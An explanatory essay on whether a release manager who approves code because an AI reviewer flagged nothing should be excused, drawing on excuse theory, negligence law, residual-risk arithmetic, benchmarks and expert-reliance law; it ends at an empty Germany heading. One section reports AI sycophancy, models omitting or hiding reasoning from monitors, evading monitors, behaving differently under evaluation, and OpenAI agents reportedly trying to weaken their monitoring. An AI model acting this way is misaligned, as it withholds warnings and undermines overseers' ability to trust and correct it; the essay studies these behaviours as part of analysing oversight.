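# When reliance on an AI assistant's silence should excuse human overseers

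## What does it mean to rely on an AI's silence, and what would an excuse do?

Human oversight of AI means having a person watch what an AI system does and step in when something goes wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity, for which an organisation has to assign people, train them and put them in a position to intervene. Increasingly, AI systems also help overseers, the people whose job includes catching problems in work or decisions before they cause harm. The system examines the work first and flags whatever looks wrong. If it flags nothing, the overseer often lets the work through. If that work then causes harm, someone has to decide whether to blame the overseer and whether the AI's silence should count in her favour.

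Suppose a release manager at a software company approves about 1,000 code changes each month. A full-time job has roughly 160 hours in a month, so even if she did nothing else she would have less than ten minutes for each change. An AI reviewer reads every change before she does and comments where it finds a problem. It makes no comment on one change that contains a flaw. She approves the change, and the flaw exposes customers' personal data.

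Her situation is ordinary. GitHub runs one of the main platforms for storing and reviewing code, and its March 2026 post *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that its AI tool accounts for more than one in five code reviews there. More than 12,000 organisations run the tool automatically on every proposed change, and in 29% of its reviews it posts nothing. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, reports that the company's own reviewer finds something in 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines but in only 31% of those shorter than 50, so most small changes pass without a finding. The company adds that approving a change is "still a human call".

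Something close to the example happened in June 2026. The data company Snowflake merged a change that let any GitHub user run commands on its build machinery by opening an issue with a specially written title. GitHub's automated security scan had analysed the file and flagged nothing. According to the security company Wiz (2026), GitHub's Copilot had also checked the change and given it the all-clear. Wiz's own AI tool found the flaw five days later and used it to get into Snowflake's internal project tracker. Snowflake fixed the flaw the same day and found no sign that any unauthorised party had got in.

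### Words and silence

One of the two tools at Snowflake gave an all-clear, and the other merely failed to flag a problem. That difference matters to anyone who wants to rely on them. When a lawyer tells a client that a contract is lawful, the client can point to a statement with a subject and a scope, and if it is false, the lawyer was wrong to make it. The release manager has only her own inference that the reviewer read the change, would have noticed a dangerous flaw and would have told her about it. Any part of that inference can be false even if nobody has said anything false.

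American securities law draws a related distinction, though for speakers rather than listeners. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue over a "pure omission" under a central rule against misleading statements, though the rule still covers half-truths. The Court described a pure omission as silence in circumstances that give it no special significance. The case does not settle when a person may rely on an adviser's silence, but it suggests a useful test, which is whether the circumstances give that silence special significance. A company that sets up a tool to read every change and comment on the dangerous ones has arguably created such circumstances.

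How much significance the silence deserves depends on why the tool was silent, and there are more possible reasons than one might expect. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the user documentation for its reviewer, describes several:

- The review ran and found no issues. The status entry attached to the change then records that.
- The review crashed or ran out of time. The status entry shows the failure, but nothing blocks the change and no findings appear.
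- The company had reached its monthly spending limit, so the tool skipped the review and left a comment to that effect.
- The company's own instructions told the tool to post no findings on certain files or certain kinds of problem.
- The programmer altered the change after the review, and the company had set the tool to review each change only once.

A manager who opens the status entry can tell a crash from a clean result, but one who only looks for warnings may not. Neither will learn from the absence of comments that a rule written a year ago exempts the folder containing the flaw. Silence is also partly a product decision. GitHub tunes its tool on the principle that "silence is better than noise", which is sensible because programmers would otherwise get too many trivial comments, but it means that someone chose the threshold for commenting. Calculating how much silence is worth as evidence,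 once the tool has actually checked the code, needs separate treatment.

### Justification, excuse, mitigation and safe harbour

Suppose the manager now has to defend herself. In *Justification, Excuse, and Mitigation in Criminal Law*, the legal philosopher John Gardner compares different answers to the question "Why did you hit him?" A man who says he had to protect himself offers a justification, because he claims that hitting was the right thing to do. A man who says he lost his temper after an afternoon of provocation offers an excuse, because he accepts that hitting was wrong but claims it was an understandable human reaction. A man who says a new medicine left him with no idea what he was doing denies responsibility, so he has nothing to justify or excuse.

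The release manager might try to justify approving the change. Perhaps it closed a security hole that attackers were already using, and a day's delay would have exposed more customers than the new flaw did. Or she might argue that letting unflagged changes through was the right policy, because reading them all would take more effort than it was worth, and that any such policy produces an occasional loss. That is a serious argument, but it is mainly for whoever set the policy to make. She is more likely to offer an excuse. She grants that the change should not have gone out, but says that a conscientious person in her position, knowing what she knew, would have approved it too.

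Philosophers disagree about what an excuse is. On the familiar account, people who plead an excuse deny that they were responsible or culpable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Criminal Law* sets out Gardner's challenge to the idea that they deny responsibility. Someone who commits a crime because a gunman threatens her life does not claim that she had lost the ability to reason. She claims that she lived up to what others could reasonably expect of her, even though her reasons were not good enough to make the act right. This account suits overseers such as the release manager, who wants people to see her as a competent professional. It also gives her more to prove, because her job is to catch flaws and she has to show that no one could fairly have expected her to catch this one.

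Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, apply the distinction to people who oversee AI. In their example, an AI agent handles a research leader's correspondence and, over some weeks, declines a student's requests for supervision. The leader can justify the pattern if her instructions were adequate and more urgent commitments rightly came first. She can excuse it if the instructions had a gap that she could not reasonably have known about. Either defence removes the usual grounds for blaming her, but Baum and colleagues think she still owes the student an answer, even if she did everything right. The philosopher David Shoemaker's work suggests an objection, since it is unclear how a person can be answerable for a harm that she had no chance to foresee. Baum and colleagues reply that she could have taken precautions earlier against harms of that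 type. This reply applies fairly easily to the release manager, who may have had no way to spot this flaw on the day but could have asked months before which files the reviewer skips.

Mitigation is weaker than an excuse. It leaves the finding of guilt or fault in place but reduces the consequences. Gardner points out that criminal courts allow only a short, heavily regulated list of defences but will hear almost anything in mitigation, including a defence that has already failed. So a manager who cannot persuade a tribunal that approving the change was excusable may still get a lighter penalty because her employer gave her 1,000 changes a month to review.

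A safe harbour works differently from all of these. It is a legal rule that protects a person from liability if she meets stated conditions, which she can check before she acts. The lawyer Nanda Min Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, gives the example of the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, which protects developers who follow a nationally recognised risk management framework, such as the one from NIST, the US standards institute. The certainty is attractive, but someone can meet every condition and still have behaved badly, or miss one and deserve no blame at all.

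### Excused from what?

Taken broadly, an excuse is a reason not to blame, punish or hold liable a person whose act or omission was still wrong or harmful. Different people decide on each of these consequences, and a reason to spare an overseer one of them may not be a reason to spare her another. The question of whether she should be excused is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the consequence.

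Moral blame comes in degrees and depends heavily on what the manager knew and what she could have found out. Workplace discipline depends more on what her employer told her to do. A company that instructed her to approve unflagged changes, and praised her for speed, has weak grounds for dismissing her for doing so. Regulators may give less weight to both her knowledge and her instructions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes an argument for fining companies that break health and safety rules whether or not anyone was culpable, since fines do less damage than prison and a strict rule is harder to escape. The same reasoning could apply to data protection, in which case the manager's good excuse would not spare her company the fine.

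Excuses are most widely available against criminal punishment. Most serious offences require intention or recklessness, and recklessness means knowingly running an unjustified risk, so a manager who had no idea that anything was wrong was not reckless. But some offences require only negligence, and overseers can be charged with them. Htin recounts that after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the company reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide.

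*Inexcusable Wrongs* (Goldberg, 2015) argues that tort law, under which victims sue for injuries, hardly recognises excuses, which makes damages the awkward case. In an interview with Harvard Law School, Goldberg gave the example of a driver who has been careful all his life and slips once, but may still have to pay despite his record. Goldberg defends this because tort law leaves it to victims, rather than officials, to decide whether to accept a wrongdoer's excuse. The manager who faces a damages claim therefore needs a stronger argument than "it was wrong but understandable". She has to argue that she was not careless in the first place, using the AI's silence as evidence.

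Excusing her does not undo the leak of the customers' data or compensate anyone for it. If she does not bear the cost, her employer, an insurer, the AI's developer or the customers themselves will. Excusing her also does not settle what the others owe. Baum and colleagues reject the idea that one person's greater responsibility leaves less for the rest, and they treat compensation as a separate question from who must answer for the harm.

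### Negligence, proof and good faith

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. The standard of care is the level of care that the law requires, and courts measure it by what a reasonable person would have done in the circumstances rather than by how hard this defendant tried. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law which Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty* reproduces, names the main factors: how likely harm was, how severe it would foreseeably be, and how burdensome the precautions were. The Learned Hand formula, which Htin uses for AI oversight, compresses these into an inequality. A person is negligent if she omits a precaution for which

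B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss.

Suppose that a careful reading of one change takes half an hour and costs $50, that a data leak would cost $2 million, and that a careful reader would catch half of the flaws that the AI misses. If one unflagged change in 10,000 would cause a leak, reading a change prevents an expected loss of $100, and skipping it is careless. If the figure is one in 100,000, reading prevents an expected loss of only $10, and skipping is reasonable. Courts rarely do this calculation explicitly, but the same reasoning applies. The AI's silence matters to negligence because it bears on P, and a manager who has no idea what P is cannot say whether skipping the reading is careless.

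The burden of checking (B) also depends on who bears it. Checking 1,000 changes a month at half an hour each would take 500 hours, the work of about three people. She cannot hire them but her employer can, so leaving changes unchecked may be reasonable for her and negligent for the company. Htin describes an extreme version in hospitals. If an AI tool detects tumours from patterns that no clinician can see, checking its results by eye is close to impossible, and B has no sensible upper limit.

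The burden of proof decides who loses when the facts remain unclear. In a negligence claim, it normally lies with the injured person. According to the Arizona Supreme Court in *Quiroz v. ALCOA*, a plaintiff must prove, among other things, a duty of care, a breach of the standard of care and a causal connection. The usual civil standard is "more likely than not". Even a careless release manager could escape liability if an attentive reader would also have missed the flaw, because her inattention would not have caused the harm. In criminal trials, the prosecution must prove the offence beyond reasonable doubt. But a person who claims a safe harbour will usually have to show that she met its conditions. This is a practical problem for anyone who relied on an AI's silence because, while a lawyer's opinion leaves a letter in the file, an AI that flagged nothing may leave no record of what it examined.

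Finally, good faith is about honesty. The manager acts in good faith if she believes that the reviewer has checked the change and she has no improper reason for approving it. She does not act in good faith if she knows that the reviewer has been crashing all week and approves the change anyway because a deadline is close. But good faith alone doesn't show reasonable care, since a manager who has never wondered what the tool checks may be honest and still negligent.

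When a person whose job includes catching problems lets one through because an AI system raised no objection, under what conditions should she be excused, and from which consequences? The law has long dealt with a similar case, people who relied in good faith on human experts. It broadly sets three conditions for excusing them: they disclosed the relevant facts to the expert, the expert was competent, and relying on the advice was reasonable.

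## When is an AI's silence evidence that nothing is wrong?

An excuse based on an AI's silence can be no stronger than the evidence that silence provides. If the reviewer would have posted nothing whether or not the change was safe, the release manager learned nothing from the absence of comments, even if she relied on it honestly. It therefore helps to establish when silence is evidence before asking how the law should treat her reliance.

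### "If that were true, I would have heard"

People reason from silence all the time. Suppose that Victoria, who works in Manhattan, overhears a colleague saying that Canada has declared war on the United States. She dismisses it, because if it were true she would have heard by now. The example comes from *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, an article that builds on the work of the philosopher Sanford Goldberg (not the Goldberg who wrote about excuses in tort law). Goldberg's own essay on this reasoning is called *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). He describes the resulting beliefs as "coverage-supported" and thinks that they can amount to knowledge if five conditions hold. Applied to the release manager, they are roughly these:

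- **Source existence.** Some source tends to report on matters of this kind. A tool that her company set up to check only the formatting of code is not a source on security flaws.
- **Reliable coverage.** The source dependably finds out about such matters and reports them.
- **Sufficient interval.** The source has had enough time. She has to wait until the review finishes, and if a programmer edits the change afterwards, the reviewer needs time to look again.
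- **Silence.** She has received no report of a problem.
- **Receptivity.** She would have come across a report if there had been one. This fails if findings go to a dashboard that she never opens.

Goldberg was writing about newspapers and other human informants, but his account also applies to machines. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, note that his talk of investigating and reporting suggests a source with agency, which fits poorly with sources such as eyesight. They therefore ask only whether the source tracks the facts and makes evidence of them available. On that version, we can ask whether an AI reviewer's silence is informative without first settling whether the reviewer "advises" anyone.

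A person can be justified in believing that nothing is wrong without knowing it. Victoria knows that there is no war only if the conditions hold. She is justified in believing it if she is properly sensitive to how news gets made and distributed, even if, unknown to her, her newspapers could not report on wars during that hour. The release manager would be in a similar position if a dependable reviewer had failed for the first time that morning and given no sign of it. Its silence would be worthless as evidence, but her belief that the change was sound would still be reasonable. An excuse seems to depend more on justification than on knowledge, since she needs an excuse only if her belief was false.

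Sensitivity is hard to achieve. The same article describes Jim, a white industrial worker in 1980s Detroit, who hears that the police keep stopping Black drivers for no legitimate reason. He rejects the claim because he thinks the *Detroit Free Press* would have reported it. The claim is true, but injustice has kept it out of his sources and left him unable to sense that they are unreliable on this subject. Goldberg, writing in the Illinois Times, gives the milder case of a friend who denied that extreme world poverty had fallen, saying he would have heard about it. Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, concludes that people can wrongly believe they are covered, and that there may be no relevant difference from the inside between someone who is covered and someone who isn't.

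AI systems make this mistake easy to make. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) observes that people in conversation often draw inferences from what goes unsaid. It also warns that the versatility of large language models, which power chatbots and tools like the manager's reviewer, can create an illusion of universal competence that hides weaknesses in particular domains. A manager who has seen the reviewer make shrewd comments on database code may assume that it would also have commented on a flaw in the encryption. She needs some information about how often the tool misses flaws, because her confidence in it isn't evidence that it catches them.

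### How much risk remains after silence

Suppose 20 of the manager's 1,000 monthly changes are defective. The reviewer catches 90% of defects, so its miss rate, the share of real problems it fails to flag, is 10%. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 980 sound changes. It is therefore silent on 2 defective changes and 931 sound ones, 933 in all. The residual risk, the chance that a change is defective when the reviewer is silent about it, is 2 in 933, or 0.21%.

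The general formula is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

residual risk = (m × p) / (m × p + (1 − f) × (1 − p))

where p is the share of changes that are defective before anyone reviews them (the base rate), m is the miss rate and f is the share of sound changes that the reviewer wrongly flags. The top line is the share of all changes that are defective and unflagged. The bottom line is the share of all changes that are unflagged, whether defective or sound.

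If the reviewer catches only 60% of defects, it is silent on 939 changes, of which 8 are defective, and the residual risk rises to 0.85%. If it never saw the file that contains the problem, it is as likely to be silent about a defective change as about a sound one, so its silence leaves the risk at the original 2%.

When defects are rare and false alarms are few, the residual risk is close to m × p, the miss rate times the base rate. So a manager can't judge silence from the tool's quality alone. If a rushed quarter raises the number of defective changes from 20 to 100, the same reviewer, still catching 90%, leaves 10 defects among 865 silent changes. The residual risk rises to about 1.2%, more than five times what it was.

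These figures give part of P in the negligence formula. In the earlier example, a careful reading cost $50 and had an even chance of catching a flaw that would lead to a $2 million leak. Not every defect causes a leak, but with the reviewer that catches 90% of defects, reading an unflagged change is worth the money if more than about one in 43 of the missed defects would. With the reviewer that catches 60%, the threshold is about one in 170. Whether skipping the reading was careless may therefore depend on a miss rate that the manager has never seen.

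A low risk per change can also add up. Even the better reviewer lets about 2 defects through each month, or 24 a year, and a manager who relies on its silence should expect that. If one of the 24 does damage, that alone doesn't show that she was wrong to rely on the tool. She could still have been wrong to rely on it for that particular file, even if its average miss rate is low, because the average combines silences with very different causes.

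### The AI did not look

The crashes, spending limits and exempted folders described earlier all leave the reviewer silent about material it never examined. Suppose a company rule exempts the folders that 200 of the 1,000 changes touch, and defects are spread evenly across the 1,000. A reviewer that catches 90% of defects elsewhere misses all 4 defects in the exempt changes and, on average, 1.6 of the 16 in the rest. The residual risk averages about 0.6% across all the changes it is silent about, but it is 0.21% for those it examined and 2% for the exempt ones. Unless a manager knows about the exemption, she has no reason to focus on the 200 exempt changes, which contain most of the missed defects.

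A tool can also read an entire change and still lack the evidence it needs to find a defect. *CR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI code reviewers, tested four tools and found that none caught any of the memory defects, which are errors in how a program uses the computer's memory. According to the paper, these errors generally show up in records of the program running, which a reviewer reading code does not have. The tools also struggled with defects that can be found only by understanding the wider system, much of which lies outside the proposed change. Even if the status entry truthfully records that the review was complete, the tool's silence about memory defects is almost no evidence that there are none. A statement of coverage therefore has to list kinds of problem as well as files.

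Giving an AI reviewer more material may not make its silence better evidence that nothing is wrong. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested eight AI models on the same 350 code changes in three versions: the changed lines alone, those lines with the contents of their files, and a fuller version with context from elsewhere in the project. All eight did worse as the context grew. A company that shows its AI reviewer more code may reduce the number of problems it misses because it never saw the relevant code, but increase the number it misses despite having seen it.

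AI laboratories also have reason to worry about coverage. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI has reported that some of its own agents tried to weaken the monitoring of its internal workloads.

### The AI looked and missed the problem

The best evidence on ordinary misses in code comes from *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the same benchmark. The paper took defects that developers had found and fixed in open-source projects, and traced each one to the change that introduced it. It used an AI model to filter out defects that a reviewer could not have inferred from the code, so most of the remaining misses should be failures to spot defects that reviewers could have found. It then tested nine AI reviewers on 174 of these changes.

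The best of the AI code reviewers tested caught about a third of the known defects. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google, caught 8.1%, yet 78% of its comments identified the known defect or made another valid suggestion. A manager who judges the tool by experience sees mostly sensible comments every day and comes to trust it, but she never sees the defects it missed. The quality of its comments gives her very little evidence that code it doesn't comment on is free of defects.

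More encouragingly, when the researchers had the two strongest models criticise and revise their own reviews, the models caught 46% and 49% of high-severity defects, against 27% and 26% of medium-severity ones. This step raised the share of compatibility defects that GPT-5.2 caught from 13% to 44%, so a reviewer's miss rate depends on more than which model it runs on. Companies can now use newer models than GPT-5.2, and today's best reviewers probably miss less. The test covers only open-source Python projects, and more than a third of the changes come from a single project.

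Kumar's eight models caught between 15% and 31% of the issues in his test when they saw only the changed lines. He used a different yardstick, counting problems that human reviewers had raised, which leaves out whatever the humans also missed and may include matters of taste. Pereira and colleagues avoid this yardstick partly because even expert reviewers disagree about design. A low score on Kumar's test therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the AI overlooked something dangerous. Results also vary by programming language. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), which tests models on multi-round reviews, reports that most of them caught markedly fewer defects in languages such as TypeScript and C#, so a company that writes in C# can't safely rely on a miss rate measured on Python.

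AI reviewers do much better on some tasks. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) planted flaws in 24 models that predict medical outcomes. Some of the flaws were reversals, in which a condition that should have raised a patient's predicted risk lowered it. The AI auditor could only send the models queries and study their answers. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. It audited each model three times and the three runs always agreed, so there were only 24 independent results, and the 95% interval for the detection rate is 80% to 99%. The auditor missed the smallest of the planted reversals all three times. Repeating the review would not have helped, and a manager who runs the same tool twice shouldn't treat the second silence as independent evidence that nothing is wrong.

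The table applies these detection rates to the manager's situation. The assumed rates of defective items (2%) and of sound items wrongly flagged by the tool (5%) come from the example, not from the studies.

| Source | What the AI reviewed | Problems caught | Residual risk after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* | Medical prediction models with planted flaws | 96% | 0.09% |
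| Pereira and colleagues, best reviewers | Code changes with known defects | 33% | 1.4% |
| Kumar, eight models | Code changes with issues raised by people | 15–31% | 1.5–1.8% |
| Pereira and colleagues, Gemini Code Assist | Code changes with known defects | 8.1% | 1.9% |

In the last row, silence lowers the risk only from 2% to 1.9%, which is hardly better than no review. In the first row, it lowers the risk by a factor of more than 20, though this figure is uncertain because the auditor's 80% to 99% interval for the detection rate implies a residual risk between 0.43% and 0.02%. A general claim that AI silence is or isn't reliable evidence would therefore be wrong for one of these rows. The figures that software companies publish most readily, such as how many reviews end without a comment, don't help a manager place a tool in the table, because they don't measure how often silence is wrong.

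### The AI treated the problem as minor

Sometimes a tool detects a problem but leaves it out of its report because it falls below a threshold. Silence is therefore evidence only that nothing has happened that the source would have reported. Levy gives an example involving newspapers. Suppose a video argues that climate scientists have the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide slightly wrong, and that the range should be 2.45 to 3.98 degrees rather than 2.5 to 4. Viewers can't dismiss this claim by saying they would have heard about it, because no newspaper would report so small a revision.

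When a tool is designed to comment sparingly, its silence means at most that it found nothing above its threshold for commenting. That is fine if the threshold matches the release manager's own idea of what matters, but it may not. For example, an AI reviewer sees that a change writes extra data to a log file, which is usually harmless. The manager may know that the data includes customers' medical histories and that an outside contractor can read the log, while the AI may not.

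Raising the threshold for reporting a problem reduces false alarms but increases misses. *From Static to Dynamic* found that two models, Qwen3-Max and Kimi-K2, were conservative about reporting defects and consistently caught few of them as a result. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) faced the same trade-off when it built an AI monitor to detect cheating by models during its tests. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then checked it against cases of cheating that people had identified by hand to estimate how many it missed. Because the monitor may still miss some, AISI treats its counts as a lower bound on the number of cheating attempts. This is a sensible way to interpret a tool's silence, because AISI did not infer that unflagged runs were honest and had at least tried to measure the miss rate before relying on the counts.

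A manager can't tell from an AI tool's silence whether it missed a problem or rated it minor. The difference still matters when deciding who is at fault. If the tool's records show that it found the flaw but ranked it too low to mention, the questions about fault shift to who set the ranking and whether the manager knew about that ranking.

### The warning got lost

A tool can produce a warning that never reaches the overseer. Pedersen and Kallestrup endorse the philosopher Axel Gelfert's requirement that evidence must spread beyond the source that first picks it up. In the news chain they have in mind, a field reporter tells a global agency, which tells a national one, and a reader can infer something from silence only if every link works. AI review often has a similar chain. One program examines the code, another removes duplicates and low-ranked findings, a third posts what is left, and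 an email filter may hide the result from the person who approves the change. If three links each pass on 95% of genuine warnings, only about 86% get through. A reviewer that detects 90% of defects then delivers a warning for only 77% of them, and the manager's residual risk roughly doubles, to about 0.5%.

An AI's analysis can also contain a warning that its final verdict leaves out. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) classifies the errors that language models make when they look for security holes. In one of its eight types, the model's step-by-step analysis contradicts its conclusion. For example, the model finds that the code breaks a rule against using memory the program has already released, then concludes that the code is not vulnerable. Anyone who read the analysis would see the problem, but if the company's software passes on only the verdict, the manager gets no warning.

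Lost warnings are more likely than misses to leave a trace that an investigator may find, such as a logged finding or a contradiction in the saved analysis. The trace proves that the problem was detectable, which can hurt the manager's case, but it may also prove that nobody showed her the warning, which can help it. If she did receive the warning but overlooked it among forty others, the AI was not silent, and she needs a different defence.

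### The AI detected the problem and withheld it

It isn't obvious when an AI system has noticed a problem and withheld it, but a workable test is whether the problem appears in the system's written reasoning, or in its answer to a direct question, but not in its report to the overseer. Withholding doesn't require a plan to deceive, since training can produce it by rewarding agreeable answers.

Sycophancy is the tendency of language models to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) summarises earlier work by Sharma and colleagues that traced it to training. Both human raters and the automated systems that learn from their ratings favour agreeable answers over correct ones. A model trained on such ratings may learn to drop a correct objection because the user disliked it.

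*FIGS* (2026), a benchmark of sycophancy over long conversations, has an example close to the manager's situation. A programmer asks GLM 5.3, a language model, to look over performance results for a new database. After several rounds of questions and fixes, he asks whether it would approve the database for the highest level of certification. The model answers yes, then lists evidence to see before voting and a remaining doubt. Because these reservations come after the approval the user was hoping for, someone in a hurry could stop at "I'd greenlight it" and miss them. A model that buries a reservation like this could easily leave it out.

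How common this is depends on the test. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) found that an older set of sycophancy questions no longer distinguishes between leading models, because they hardly ever fail it. Claude Haiku 4.5 did fail a subtler test, which used ten personal disputes in which other readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. It went along with the writer's framing in half of them when it reasoned in the ordinary way, and in none with a different prompting method. With so few disputes, the exact rates mean little. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* found that moving a single instruction from one part of the test to another reversed the measured difference between two models, which is a reason for caution about rates in general.

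Most of this work studies conversations in which the user's wishes are clear. An automatic reviewer that reads a change before anyone has expressed a view is less likely to be swayed toward agreement. The risk is much greater when a manager asks a chatbot "this looks fine to ship, doesn't it?", so the manager should give less weight to its lack of objections.

More troublingly, a system might withhold information in a way that its overseers can't detect. The main recent evidence concerns AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, often while a second AI monitors them. If the monitor raises no alarm, people let the agent continue, so they too are relying on an AI's silence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), by a team at AISI, reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some of them faster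 than the team had expected. AISI's accompanying *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. Reliable miss rates for these techniques will therefore often not exist.

One of those properties is written reasoning. Many models write out their working before they answer, and an investigator can read it to find out whether a reviewer missed a flaw or saw it and kept quiet. According to 凤凰网's account of the report, recent models are increasingly able to work without it. GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing down any steps, up from about 6 minutes for the previous best model. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they have difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words.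 In simulated tests, some recent models also got past monitors more often than earlier models did when the monitors saw only their actions.

These findings undermine the use of a model's reasoning to tell whether it withheld a warning or missed the flaw. If the reasoning doesn't mention the flaw, that is becoming weaker evidence that the model never detected it. This could matter to a release manager's excuse, since she could hardly have discovered a withheld warning that left no trace. But the findings don't show that AI reviewers are hiding defects from release managers. The tests of omission used explicit instructions, and the report has no data on how often models omit things unprompted in ordinary use. AISI also thinks that monitoring still works where misbehaviour is hard to conceal or takes a lot of reasoning.

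The residual-risk calculation assumes that a tool misses the same share of defects in use as it did in testing. In one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. OpenAI found that its agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning after being told that a monitor was watching. If an AI reviewer behaves differently when it detects a test, its miss rate on planted defects may be lower than its miss rate on the real changes that a manager approves.

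## When does the law excuse people who relied on human experts?

Suppose the release manager has doubts about a change and asks a human security consultant to look at it. He tells her it is safe, she approves it, and it leaks customers' data. Courts and legislatures have worked out when relying on advice like this excuses someone, mostly for company directors and taxpayers, who often have to make decisions that call for more expertise than they have. Some legal systems would protect a person in her position much more readily than others.

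### Delaware: a presumption of proper reliance

Many of the largest American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its law on directors' duties matters far beyond the state. Under section 141(e) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on the company's records, or on information, opinions, reports or statements from its officers, employees and board committees. The same protection applies when they rely in good faith on outsiders, if they reasonably believe the matter is within the outsider's "professional or expert competence" and the outsider was chosen with reasonable care.

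Shareholders find this protection hard to overcome. Disney hired Michael Ovitz as its president in 1995, and he left after 14 months with a severance package worth $130 million. The board had taken advice on his contract from Graef Crystal, a compensation expert, who later admitted that nobody had worked out what the severance might cost, although the figures were available. In the Delaware Supreme Court's *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), the judges nevertheless presumed that the directors had relied on Crystal properly, and held that his regrets in hindsight did not rebut the presumption. To rebut it, the shareholders had to allege specific facts showing, for example, that:

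- the directors did not in fact rely on the expert;
- they did not rely on him in good faith;
- they did not reasonably believe that the advice was within his professional competence;
- nobody took reasonable care in selecting him, and the directors were to blame for that;
- the directors overlooked something so obvious that this was gross negligence, whatever the expert's "advice or lack of advice"; or
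- the decision was so unconscionable that it amounted to waste or fraud.

The complaint alleged none of these, but the court let the shareholders try again. The trial took 37 days, according to the Delaware Supreme Court's later opinion. The directors finally won in 2006, as JURIST's *Delaware high court upholds Disney severance ruling* (2006) reports.

The directors of Trans Union, a railcar leasing company, did worse. In September 1980 its chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, arranged to sell the company for $55 a share and called a board meeting for the following day without telling most of the directors why. He spoke for 20 minutes about the merger agreement, which he had not read and which arrived too late for anyone else to study. Donald Romans, the chief financial officer, told the board that $55 was at the low end of the range of fair prices. The directors approved the sale after about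 two hours.

In *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, Horsey (1985) wrote for the majority of the Delaware Supreme Court that neither Van Gorkom nor Romans had given the board a report of the kind that section 141(e) protected. Van Gorkom knew too little about the agreement he was describing. Romans had studied whether a buyer could borrow the purchase price and repay it from the company's cash flow, not what the company was worth. A report had to bear on the decision and deserve "good faith, not blind, reliance". In these circumstances the directors had a duty to ask questions, and Horsey thought a few would have been enough for them to learn from Romans that his figures were rough and that senior managers widely considered the offer too low. The court found the directors grossly negligent, which is Delaware's threshold for liability over an uninformed decision. Section 141(e) now also covers "statements",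 but that would hardly have protected them, because nobody who spoke at the meeting had valued the company.

Open Casebook's *Smith v. Van Gorkom* describes the case as the only one in which Delaware courts made disinterested directors pay for a breach of the duty of care, and suggests that a court would probably not do the same on those facts today. Delaware soon let companies rule out such damages in their charters, and most now do. Directors also have insurance. The legal scholar Alexandros Rokas writes in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* that section 141(e) therefore comes up less often than one might imagine.

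### Australia: an independent assessment

Australian directors have to do more with the advice they receive. Section 189 of the Corporations Act covers information and advice from employees, professional advisers, fellow directors and board committees. The director must believe on reasonable grounds that an employee is reliable and competent in the matter, or that the matter is within an outside expert's expertise. The director must also rely in good faith, and only after making "an independent assessment of the information or advice". A court will then presume the reliance was reasonable unless the other side proves that it wasn't.

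To assess advice independently, a director has to read or listen to it and apply whatever skill and judgment she has, according to Hodge and Tame, two barristers who advised the Australian Institute of Company Directors. Her assessment need not be comprehensive or start from scepticism. But what she already knows can raise the standard. If an employee has often given the board wrong figures, she may have to scrutinise his next set more closely, even if she believes he is honest. She also can't rely on advice that rests on claims she knows are false, or on a newly qualified lawyer's opinion about a complex transaction worth many millions.

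Section 189 covers directors who take advice but still make the decision themselves, while section 190 covers those who delegate the decision to someone else. *Corporate responsibility and directors' duties in the era of Artificial Intelligence* (Bell, 2026), a lecture by the Chief Justice of New South Wales, explains that directors are responsible for what a delegate does as if they had done it themselves. A director is excused only if she believed on reasonable grounds, "at all times", that the delegate would comply with the duties that bind directors. She must also have believed, on reasonable grounds and in good faith, that the delegate was reliable and competent, and have made proper inquiries if the circumstances called for them.

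The release manager is not a company director, but the distinction fits her work. If she asks the consultant what he thinks and then decides, she is taking advice. If she lets him approve changes in her name, she has delegated, and her confidence in him must stay reasonable for as long as the arrangement lasts. According to Byrne, legislators introduced both sections in 1999 to help company officers, who have to rely on other people's information and advice.

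The wider Australian case law also limits how much checking a director must do. Bell quotes Justice Lee's summary in *ASIC v Bekier* (2026) that directors may rely on managers without verifying what they are told, unless they know of facts that should stop them or would know of them if they took ordinary care. If something makes a director suspicious, or would make a prudent director suspicious, she must look into it. Some matters are the board's own responsibility, such as the company's accounts in *ASIC v Healey*, and directors must attend to these themselves however much they trust others.

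### Germany: full disclosure and a plausibility check

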